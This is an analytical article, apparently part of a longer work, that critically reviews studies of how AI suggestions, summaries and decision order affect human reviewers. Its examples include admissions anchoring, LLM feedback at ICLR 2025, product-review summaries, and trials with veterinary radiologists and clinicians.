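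Their method first estimates how likely it is that the reviewer was anchored at a given moment. If x is the number of decisions since the last yes, the probability is

p = 1 − λe^(−λx)

where λ is a constant fitted to the data. With λ at 0.5, for example, p would be 50% straight after a yes and 96% five decisions later. The program then makes a random draw with that probability and applies this rule:

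adjusted decision = yes, if the reviewer said yes, or if the draw came out "anchored" and the classifier says yes

This rule only allows a rejection to be changed to an admission. That is odd, because it would not correct the example Echterhoff and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which a reviewer admits a borderline applicant because the files just before were weak.

The adjustment raised agreement with the committee by about 2 percentage points, all of it on applicants the committee admitted. Reviewers had said yes to 90% of them, and the adjustment raised that to 97%. Agreement stayed at 84% for applicants the committee rejected. The classifier alone agreed with the committee on 98% of admitted applicants and 99% of rejected ones.

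These last figures make it hard to attribute the gain to removing anchoring. The classifier nearly always matches the committee, so letting it overrule some of the reviewers' refusals should raise agreement with the committee, whatever caused those refusals. A fairer test would let the classifier overrule the same number of refusals at random points in the sequence and check whether targeting the long runs did any better.

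The measure of bias has a similar weakness. It is the correlation between the length of the run since the last yes and the next decision, and the adjustment moved it only from −0.25 to −0.24. Some of that correlation could exist even if no decision influenced the next. A strict reviewer who admits one applicant in ten will have long runs of refusals and will usually refuse the next applicant too. Reviewers could also read the files in any order, so someone who left the weak applicants until last would show the same pattern. In the asylum courts, random assignment of cases to judges made such explanations less likely.

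Echterhoff and colleagues treated the committee's decision as correct for most applicants, reasoning that the committee had not gone through the same sequence of files. But the committee saw the reviewers' recommendations, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much this affected the results. They had also trained the classifier on committee decisions. The study can therefore show that adjusted decisions agree more with the committee's, but not that the university admitted better students.

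They repeated the exercise with 90 online workers, who read customer reviews of products and said whether they were interested in each product. The star rating given by the customer who wrote the review served as the correct answer. This avoids the circularity, since the rating existed before the workers decided, but it counts a worker as wrong for saying they have no interest in a five-star romance novel. The adjustment raised agreement with the star ratings by about 5 points. Part of that gain came from products with poor ratings, where the rule as published could not have helped because it never changes a yes to a no.

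Echterhoff and colleagues also tested whether changing the order of the cases could prevent the errors. A neural network used each worker's past decisions to estimate how anchored they were. A second program, trained by trial and error, used that estimate to choose the next product to show. Agreement with the star ratings was about 7 points higher than with a random order, while alternating strong and weak products raised it by 3 points. The workers saw no suggestions, so a model's answer could not have anchored them. The researchers tested reordering only on products because they thought it unethical to experiment on live admissions.

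No reviewer in these tests saw a proposed change and decided whether to accept it. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that their anchoring estimate could flag decisions for a second look, which would make it a tool like the one for the thirty flats. But the retrospective gains come from a program overriding people's decisions, so they don't show what those people would have done if it had prompted them to reconsider.

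### A trial with about 45,000 peer reviews

At ICLR 2025, the language model described earlier commented on finished reviews, and reviewers could edit their reviews or ignore the comments. Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for comments. That put 22,467 reviews in the comment group and 22,364 in the control group. In the comment group, 18,946 reviews received comments. The program classified another 2,692 as needing none, and the comments it generated for the remaining 829 failed its quality checks.

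Five instances of the model worked in sequence. Two "actors" separately read the paper and the review and drafted comments, so that one might catch what the other missed. An "aggregator" merged their lists. A "critic" checked quotations and factual claims against the paper and removed petty comments, and a "formatter" set each comment beside the passage it was about. Four automatic tests then rejected, for example, comments that only praised the reviewer or repeated the review. If the comments failed, the process ran once more, and if they failed again, the reviewer received nothing. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

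The designers kept the program away from the decision itself by withholding the reviewer's scores and instructing it to skip any remark that mentioned a score. It was also supposed to improve the criticisms already in the review without adding new ones, but that distinction is hard to maintain. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method only on classification and not on other visual tasks. The program drafted two questions for the authors, and the reviewer added both to the review word for word.

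Most comments asked for more detail. The program seldom told reviewers that they had misread the paper, because it had to be certain of the error and support the claim with an exact quotation. Such comments are the most likely to correct a decision, but even then the reviewer might not concede the point. One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the program replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

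Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the program's effect because it leaves out reviews that were selected for comments but received none, many of which were already good. If none of those reviews changed, the update rate for the whole comment group would be 22.4%. The comments therefore led to extra edits in at least 13% of selected reviews, and probably somewhat more.

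The edits made reviews longer. Between the first version and the end of the review period, the average review grew by 21 words in the comment group and 7 in the control group. Because assignment was random, the 14-word difference is a causal effect. Thakkar and colleagues also report growth of 80 words among reviewers who updated after receiving comments, but those reviewers were self-selected. People who submitted early were more likely to update, which suggests that those who updated were already more organised or committed. However, ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* points out that the whole-group average understates the effect on people who used the comments, because it includes those who ignored them.

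Self-selection also affects the evidence on quality. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them, whereas reviewers across the trial acted on only about one comment in six. The 89% is good evidence that following the comments made a review clearer, but it doesn't apply to a typical review in the comment group, which its writer never edited.

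The effect seems to have carried over into the discussion that followed. Authors' replies to reviews in the comment group were 6% longer, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Authors may have written more because the criticisms were clearer, or just because they had more text to respond to.

Reviewers' scores hardly changed. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the comment group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ measurably between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for comments and 30.8% for papers with none. This difference could be due to chance, but with this many papers, the data are also compatible with a real increase of about three points. Even a clear increase would not show that decisions were better, because nobody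 knows which papers deserved acceptance.

The program suggested no score, so the steady scores don't prove that peer reviewers resist anchoring. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed people who had reviewed for the conference. These reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that seemed to challenge their authority to judge the paper, which fits with people's attachment to their own first scores. A tool that proposed a new score might have met more resistance or had more influence, but this trial didn't test one.

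### Later conference trials

The ICLR program used a model from mid-2024, and conferences have since given AI a larger role in reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received a complete, clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations, but they raised their own criticisms. That makes them much closer to a suggested revision than the ICLR comments were, because they could give a reviewer a new reason to think a paper was flawed.

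Reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey about these reviews agreed in only 13.8% of responses that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and disagreed in 55.6%. Yet they agreed in 46.6% of responses that it had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching. They may have stuck to their first opinions despite good evidence, or the problems may have been real but too small to matter. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasize minor issues, which lends some support to the second explanation. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group that could have shown which explanation was right. The respondents were also self-selected.

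Outside these trials, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 were associated with higher scores and higher acceptance rates. This suggested that AI help makes reviewers more generous, but those reviewers chose to use AI and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 in which banning reviewers from using language models made no measurable difference to decisions. The conference had two rules for reviewers. One banned the models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores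 were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, on a six-point scale.

This study tested rules for writing reviews, not the effect of asking people to look again, and many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using a language model admitted to using one. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to the ban or the looser rule, and ran a sample of their reviews through an AI-text detector. It classed 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. They argue that because the rules changed behaviour, disobedience alone can't explain the lack of an effect. That is fair, but the gap was only 13 points. If the rule changed how only one review in eight was written, an effect of about half a point on the scores in those reviews might not show in the average.

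As at ICLR, the clearest effect was on length. Papers under the looser rule received reviews about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing those papers rated the reviews 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that difference. Kim and colleagues had reason to check, because an earlier experiment at another conference had found that evaluators rated reviews higher when someone had padded them without adding information. The same preference could have helped the longer, revised reviews in the ICLR comparison.

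When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper by people randomly assigned to different rules, the difference in rated quality disappeared. But in the survey, 76% of reviewers who had used a language model said it improved their reviews.

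## What does a summary page do to a reviewer's decisions?

A summary page can describe the reviewer's own decisions or condense the material they have to judge. For the thirty flats, one page might show that the reviewer priced small flats far below the rest per square foot. Another might summarize each listing in two sentences. Pages about the reviewer's decisions seem to make people more aware of patterns in their choices, but there is little evidence that people make better final decisions as a result. Pages that condense the material easily change people's judgments, even when the page is wrong.

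### A picture of where people looked

Wall, Narechania and colleagues (2021), in *Left, Right, and Gender*, asked people to choose a committee of ten from 180 fictitious politicians in the US state of Georgia. The committee's job was to review public opinion on a real law banning abortion after six weeks. Each politician was a dot on a chart, and hovering over a dot showed details such as party, gender, age and policy views. In a second task, the same people chose ten films to represent a collection of 180.

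After choosing, participants could revise their selection. The summary page compared the make-up of the whole dataset, in grey, with that of the dots each participant had inspected, in blue. Women made up 32% of the politicians, so someone who had spent half their time on women would have seen a blue bar for women well above the grey one. The page didn't show whom participants had chosen, so someone who inspected both parties evenly and then picked ten Democrats would have seen a fairly balanced page.

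The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some participants worked with a live display that coloured each dot darker the more they inspected it. Some saw the summary page before revising, and the others saw it only after their final decision. Of the 50 participants, 14 had only the summary before revising, 11 had only the live display, 12 had both, and 13 had neither. Those 13 could still revise, so they served as a re-review control.

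In the politics task, people who saw the summary before revising made more changes than people who did not, but there was no such difference in the film task. No group's final committees came closer to the make-up of the dataset. If anything, people who had seen either display chose committees whose party balance was further from the dataset's than the control group's was.

Wall and colleagues suggest that the displays may have made people more aware of unconscious preferences while strengthening conscious ones. Their data can't confirm this, but many participants had deliberate preferences. One wanted mostly women on the committee because the law concerned abortion. A chart showing that this person had looked mostly at women would give them no reason to choose differently.

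The film task was a better test because its instructions asked for a representative selection, so the grey bars showed the right standard. But the page prompted no extra revisions in that task. The researchers also couldn't check whether the film selections became more representative, because their measure worked only for attributes with two values, such as party.

The evidence that the displays made people more aware of their own attention is also weaker than it looks. In the politics task, the control group more often said their pattern of attention surprised them, at least for attributes they had focused on. Wall and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the displays before the final decision made the other groups more aware. But the summary-only group, like the control group, answered the question when they first saw the page, so earlier exposure can't explain why they were less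 surprised. With groups this small, the difference may also be due to chance.

An earlier lab study by the same team includes a clear case of correction. A participant who had chosen ten Democrats looked at the display and realised that she had left on a filter that hid every Republican. She changed her committee to six Democrats and four Republicans. The display did not include any suggested politicians, so she had no suggestion to anchor on and recognised the mistake by her own standards.

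### Selection rates and a fairer rule

*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) tested pages with an explicit standard. Workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site judged invented profiles. In one task they played a landlord predicting which applicants had high incomes, and were told to select equal shares of white and non-white applicants. In the other they played a credit examiner and had to label equal shares of men and women as high-risk.

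Half the participants saw only their selection rates. For example, a participant might learn that they had predicted a high income for 25.4% of white applicants and 12.2% of non-white ones, and that closer figures would be fairer. The researchers measured unfairness by this gap, here 13.2 percentage points. The other half saw the same rates and also received lessons in a fairer rule, which a program worked out from their own decisions.

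To build the lessons, the program first fitted a simple statistical model to the participant's answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each fact, such as occupation or working hours. It then fitted a second model to the same answers, with a penalty for selecting the two groups at different rates. The second model was roughly the participant's own rule, adjusted to select the two groups at equal rates.

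Next, the program chose past answers to correct. Write w for the weights in the participant's current rule and w* for those in the fairer one. If people learn from an example as a simple learning program does, seeing it moves their weights from w to w − ηg, where g depends on the error the example exposes and η is the size of the step. The program picked the examples that made

‖w − ηg − w*‖²

as small as possible, meaning those that should bring the participant closest to the fairer rule. The page showed five of these at a time, with a chart comparing the participant's criteria and the fairer ones. In one example, the participant had predicted a low income for a self-employed man of 50 from the Philippines, and the page stated that a fair answer would have been "high".

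The program produced that correction using only the participant's answers and the requirement of equal rates. It did not use anyone's true income, although the correction reads like a fact about the man. If his income really was low, following the lesson would make the decision fairer by this measure but less accurate.

Participants made 20 judgments after each of five rounds of feedback, then 100 more in a final test. Unfairness fell for many people in both groups, and the lessons did not significantly affect the size of the drop. In the income task, 37 of the 99 participants saw only rates and 39 also had lessons. The corresponding groups in the credit task had 13 and 10 people, too few to say much on their own.

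The lessons did change how people thought about their decisions. People who received them were less confident that their final answers were fair and changed more of the criteria they said they used. In written comments, 19 of 49 noticed a bias in their own criteria, compared with 3 of 50 in the group that saw only the rates. Most of the rates-only group just adjusted the numbers, which a landlord can do by accepting a few more non-white applicants until the percentages match, without judging any individual more carefully.

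It isn't clear that all 19 had noticed a real bias. Some wrote that they had been relying on education or occupation, which are sensible to consider when predicting income. Their lower confidence is also hard to interpret. Both groups improved by similar amounts, so the people with lessons may have become too doubtful, or the people without them may have stayed overconfident.

The study also doesn't show that either page made people fairer, because it had no group without feedback. Yang and colleagues gave 459 people a first test and kept only those whose selection rates favoured the privileged group by at least 3 points. If someone ignored race and picked 20 of 100 applicants, 37 of whom were white, the gap between the two groups' selection rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. That person would have roughly a one-in-three chance of qualifying as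 biased, and would then probably look fairer on the next test even without feedback.

### The same ratings under a different name

People often report being less susceptible to bias than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot (*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, 2022). This tendency could make it easy for reviewers to dismiss a page about their own decisions. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge found that people saw more bias in a set of decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them.

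The researchers ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first, in which participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings. Each listing had a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively white or African American. The researchers then explained how a host's race might bias such ratings, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely it was that bias had influenced that set.

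Some participants saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Others saw their own ratings falsely attributed to an algorithm or to another person. Another group saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences. The falsely labelled ratings were still the participants' own, so any difference in the bias they saw had to come from the label.

Participants saw more bias in ratings when these were credited to an algorithm rather than to themselves, whether or not an algorithm had produced them. They saw about as much bias when the ratings were credited to another person, so the effect seems to come from believing that someone or something else made the decision.

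In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge attributes the blind spot to the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. When they examine their own decisions, they look for a conscious thought about race, don't remember one, and conclude that race played no part. They can't examine anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by the pattern of their decisions. In line with this, the people most prone to the blind spot showed the largest difference between themselves and the algorithm.

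Participants also seemed to be protecting their self-image. They thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for star ratings, which people can admit to using without embarrassment. Morewedge told Advanced Science News (*How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, 2024) that a summary of their own decisions helps people recognise bias, but that self-protection remains a barrier.

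Seeing more bias doesn't necessarily mean seeing it more accurately. The researchers offered some participants a cash bonus for honest answers, but they paid it for matching the judgment of another person who saw the same ratings, which tests sincerity more than accuracy. The last experiment gives better evidence. Participants could correct their own ratings, which the page credited either to them or to an algorithm trained on their decisions. They were more likely to correct ratings credited to the algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result.

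That result concerns the ratings on the page and does not establish that people's later decisions change. Someone could correct the algorithm's ratings, blame the algorithm for the bias, and rate the next host as before. To test this, researchers would need to have people rate new listings some time later, and compare those who had corrected ratings presented as the algorithm's with those who had corrected ratings presented as their own and those who had corrected none. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), which describes a tool that shows people the patterns in their YouTube data, likewise calls for following users over a longer period.

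People also saw more bias in the output of algorithms that really were trained on their ratings. A designer could use that version honestly, whereas telling reviewers that a machine had made their own decisions would be deceptive. For the thirty flats, the designer could use the page to show prices from a model fitted to the reviewer's own estimates and ask what is wrong with those prices. A reviewer who would defend their own low prices for ground-floor flats might be more willing to question the model's.

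### When the summary comes before the evidence

Amazon began testing AI-written summaries of customer reviews in 2023. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether such a summary has more influence when people read it before the reviews or after them. Their 278 participants in the United States imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They saw a description of each product, then either the summary or four reviews, then the other. After each step they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales.

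The researchers edited each real summary by hand to make a positive and a negative version that covered the same features. The reviews were real, and each product's were either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each participant saw four products, one for each combination of summary and reviews, so the summary contradicted the reviews for two of them. The summary's position stayed the same for each participant.

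On average, the summary moved people's attitudes by 0.64 points and their intention to buy by 0.6, both in the summary's direction. The next table shows the shift in attitude for each version, calculated from Wang and colleagues' fitted model for someone whose rating was average just before seeing the summary.

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
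| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, as earlier research on customer reviews would suggest. The rating scale may explain part of the difference. If people already liked a product from its description, a positive summary could not raise their rating much, but a negative one could lower it a lot.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first. But a summary would have less effect after the reviews even without anchoring, because someone who has just read four reviews has less to learn from a paragraph about the same product. If the summary did anchor people, those who read it first should still give final ratings closer to it, after reading everything, than those who read it last.

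In the published figures, reading the summary last shifted people's ratings by an average of 0.39 points, which was its whole effect on their final ratings. Reading it first caused an initial shift averaging 0.89 points, but the reviews then reversed much of it.

Across the experiment, reviews moved attitudes 0.67 points further when they contradicted the summary than when they agreed with it. People who read the reviews first hadn't seen the summary yet, so the difference must come from those who read the reviews second, and among them it must have been about 1.34 points. The reviews moved people by about 1.05 points on average, so in this group they would have moved them by about 1.72 when they contradicted the summary and 0.38 when they agreed. After a positive summary, favourable reviews would add 0.38 and unfavourable ones subtract 1.72, for an average change of −0.67, leaving an estimated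 0.22 of the summary's original 0.89 points.

This estimate is rough, but the same calculation for intention to buy gives almost the same result (0.22 for a summary read first and 0.38 for one read last). So putting the summary first did not give it more influence over the final ratings, and may have given it less.

That is reassuring only if people go on to read the reviews, as the experiment led them to do. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it. For someone who stops at the summary, the initial shift remains, and a misleading negative summary could lower a product's rating by about a point and a half out of five. Putting a summary at the top may do more harm by keeping people from reading the evidence than by biasing how they read it.

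People may not notice this influence. The summary moved participants' ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. The comparison is imperfect, since a summary can change someone's mind and still seem unhelpful once they have read the reviews. But *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar gap using a more direct question. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

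### Framing and leaving out

A summary can mislead through what it emphasises, even if it doesn't contradict its sources. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this with search pages on four publicly debated topics, using summaries with different framings, some of which emphasised harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its stance than people who saw none. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

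These topics have no known correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether people's views became better or worse, but it does show that the frame affected their conclusions. If two summaries of the same topic move readers in opposite directions, at least one must be doing more than helping them understand the evidence.

Leaving out disagreement has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to think that polarised threads were balanced. Such a summary could hide the most useful fact about a case from a reviewer. If three experts think a paper is excellent and three think its main proof is wrong, a summary with only the phrase "mixed views" omits the reason to check the proof.

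### Information or a verdict?

A summary page can give a reviewer information, which they can check and use to reach their own conclusion, or a verdict, which is the conclusion itself. For a flat, "the monthly fee is $2,400" is information and "overpriced" is a verdict. A reviewer who sees the fee still has to decide how much it matters.

Many summary pages present both facts and a standard for judging them. A chart of where someone looked is information, but placing it beside the make-up of the dataset suggests that the two should match. The selection rates that Yang and colleagues showed were facts, but the statement that closer rates are fairer was a judgment about what counts as fair. In the rates-only group, 14 of 50 people understood the rates but objected to that standard, some because they thought applicants should be judged only on ability to pay.

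People can treat even a plain number as a verdict. Govers and colleagues also found that showing what percentage of commenters agreed made people conform more to the majority. That percentage may be weak evidence of who is right, especially if the commenters copied one another.

A description of the reviewer can have the same effect. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who saw an algorithm's score of themselves shifted their behaviour towards it, even though the score was fundamentally wrong. Bauer and Gill think this is consistent with anchoring and with people using the score as an excuse for behaving less well. A page that labels someone a "strict reviewer" from thirty decisions might therefore make them stricter.

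For the thirty flats, a safer summary page would show that the reviewer's prices for ground-floor flats average $150 less per square foot than their prices for the other flats, and link to the ground-floor ones. The reviewer can then decide whether the difference is a mistake. Saying that those prices are "15% too low" requires a model of correct prices, so a page that says this should also give the model's typical error.

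Links help less with omissions. A reviewer who reads in a summary that a flat is bright can open the listing and check. If the summary leaves out the damp wall, every sentence on the page may be true, and there is no linked claim about the wall for the reviewer to check.

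## Does it help to decide before seeing the suggestion?

People who decide first are somewhat less likely to follow a model, including when it is wrong. But the main trials have not shown that their final decisions are more accurate. In one trial, clinicians who saw the model's answer from the start did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The thirty flats follow a decision-first workflow, in which the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the model's suggestion. In a suggestion-first workflow, the reviewer sees the suggestion from the start.

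### What a first answer is good for

Deciding first gives the reviewer an answer to compare with the suggestion. Suppose a reviewer sees that a model has priced a flat at $1.3 million, then writes down $1.25 million. Nobody, including the reviewer, knows what price they would have given alone. If they had already written $900,000, they could check whether the model used information they had missed, and a researcher could count how often suggestions made reviewers' answers better or worse. The reviewer would also have had to read the listing properly, and might have noticed a problem such as a damp wall.

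Deciding first can anchor reviewers to their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and regret reversals more, even when the outcome improves. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a job after an interruption.

Deciding first may also take longer. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed eye doctors at a Danish hospital who already used an AI system that marks signs of diabetic eye disease. Doctors there have an hour to finish each screening while the patient waits for the results. Six of them tried a prototype with extra steps meant to reduce anchoring, such as having to justify a decision. They agreed that anchoring was a danger, but they worried about how long the steps would take and disagreed about whether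 they would improve accuracy.

The same interviews suggest that a doctor who examines the whole image before seeing the system's marks is less likely to mistake an absence of marks for a clean result. The system checks for only one disease, so an image with no marks may still show glaucoma or a tumour.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues compared deciding before and after seeing a model's suggestions, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. The model gave a confidence percentage for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the model's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal it.

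The suggestion-first group reported 71% of the findings the model had flagged, and the decision-first group reported 65%. The gap was 11 points for non-critical findings and 2 for critical ones, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with critical findings.

Radiologists who saw the suggestion first also seemed more likely to follow the model when it was wrong than those who decided first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the suggestion-first group was right 96% of the time when the model was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the decision-first group. With so few radiologists, the 4-point difference on the model's mistakes could easily be due to chance.

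The 60% threshold provides better evidence of anchoring. Ratings of 58% and 61% are almost the same, and the radiologists could see both percentages, but only the finding at 61% had a triangle. In the suggestion-first group, the share of findings reported rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. In the decision-first group it rose from 25% to 40%, although those radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before any triangles appeared. So about 15 points of the suggestion-first group's 28-point jump probably came from the X-rays themselves, and about 13 from the triangle. A triangle adds very little information to a percentage that is already on the screen, so most of those 13 points look like anchoring.

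The decision-first group changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those where they and the model disagreed. Only 52% of the model's flags were correct, so a radiologist who had looked for a finding and seen nothing often had good reason to reject the flag. The low rate of changes is therefore not clear evidence of self-anchoring.

Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the suggestion first and 90% when they decided first, a difference too small to tell the two apart. The model alone scored 94%. High accuracy was easy to reach because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who ticked nothing would have scored 93%.

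Deciding first did not measurably slow people down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

### Making people slow down

Asking for a decision first is one of several designs, known as cognitive forcing, that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. Others delay the suggestion or show it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the model's suggestions.

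People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The radiologists who decided first likewise rated the AI as less useful. A company that chose its design based on user ratings could easily end up with the one that people over-rely on most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the ones who need it most.

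Rastogi and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring by giving people more time to consider a model's prediction of whether a student would pass, without asking them to decide first. In their first experiment, the 47 workers rejected 48% of the deliberately reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about one time in ten, however long they had. So the extra time seems to have helped them spot errors rather than just making them disagree more often. The trend only narrowly reached statistical significance.

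Extra time slows decisions, so their second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving it only when the model was most likely to be wrong. One group had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same times and also saw the confidence labeled "low" or "high".

The extra time did little by itself. When the model's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people who had the extra time and saw the confidence label got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that used the model. The label may account for most of that difference, though no group saw it without the extra time. People who never saw the model did much better on those cases, getting 61.8% right, but overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

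People who had more time on the doubtful cases without knowing why agreed less often with the model's confident predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on only the weakest predictions made the whole model look worse than it was.

### A trial with 70 clinicians

Those models could only predict outcomes or flag findings. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with a language model that could explain and discuss its diagnoses. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, so the model is now well out of date.

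Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had produced them.

In the suggestion-first group, 27 clinicians pasted the case into the program and saw the model's analysis before answering. In the decision-first group, 43 clinicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the program, read the model's analysis, and revised or kept their answers.

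The program also produced a summary page comparing the clinician's diagnoses with the model's. For each diagnosis, the page showed whether the clinician, the model or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique of the evidence. The clinician could then question the model about anything on the page.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Decision-first clinicians, final answers | 82% |
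| Suggestion-first clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which is a rounded median (89.5%), but gives means for the clinicians. The AI's mean score was 87%. Clinicians did better with the AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation, but they did not do better than the AI alone, which would have been synergy.

The 75% is also an imperfect baseline, because it comes from the decision-first clinicians' own answers before they saw the suggestion. The trial had no control group that reviewed its answers without a suggestion, so part of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from taking a second look. A second look barely helped in the flat-price experiment, but a clinician with a few more minutes might well think of another diagnosis.

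The clinicians may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew AI help was coming, but there is some evidence against this. In an earlier trial with the same cases, clinicians who used only ordinary resources had a median score of 74%.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, partly because that earlier trial found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial. Every clinician in the new trial could use the summary page, so the results can't show how much the page contributed.

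### What changed after the second opinion

The trial gives more detail on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. After seeing the AI, decision-first clinicians improved their score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. It stayed the same in 83. (These figures add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.)

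Each case was worth up to four points for these decisions, and the clinicians gained 102 points in total and lost 13. Their first answers already had full marks in 61 cases, and they improved their answers in more than half of the rest.

This result would have been good for the patients if the 52 cases had been real. But the model scored higher than the clinicians did alone, so blindly accepting its suggestions could also have produced more gains than losses.

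### Comparing the two orders

Clinicians who saw the suggestion first scored 3 points higher overall than those who decided first, but the plausible range ran from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Their finding of "no significant difference" doesn't mean that the two orders work equally well.

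On the actionable decisions, the suggestion-first group did 8.9 points better, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than if it had been the trial's main measure. Still, it doesn't support the idea that clinicians should always decide first.

The groups differed in more than the order of decision and suggestion. Decision-first clinicians were supposed to see the summary page straight after the model's analysis, while suggestion-first clinicians could choose whether to open it. The program failed to produce the page in 10% of decision-first cases.

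Clinicians who decided before seeing the suggestion took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the suggestion first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six clinicians in the decision-first group did not always follow the instructions. Excluding them widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it statistically significant.

### When the model anchors on the clinician

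The clinicians who decided first may also have received worse advice. They had pasted their own answers into the program, and these seem to have influenced the model's analysis, even though the program's instructions told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the clinician's.

Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, 29 from each group, for overlap between the model's lists and clinicians' initial diagnoses. In 48% of the decision-first cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses. The suggestion-first clinicians had not recorded initial diagnoses, so the researchers compared the model's lists from that group with the decision-first clinicians' diagnoses for the same patients. Only 3% of those lists contained all three. Lists of next steps also overlapped completely more often in decision-first cases (52%) than in suggestion-first cases (24%).

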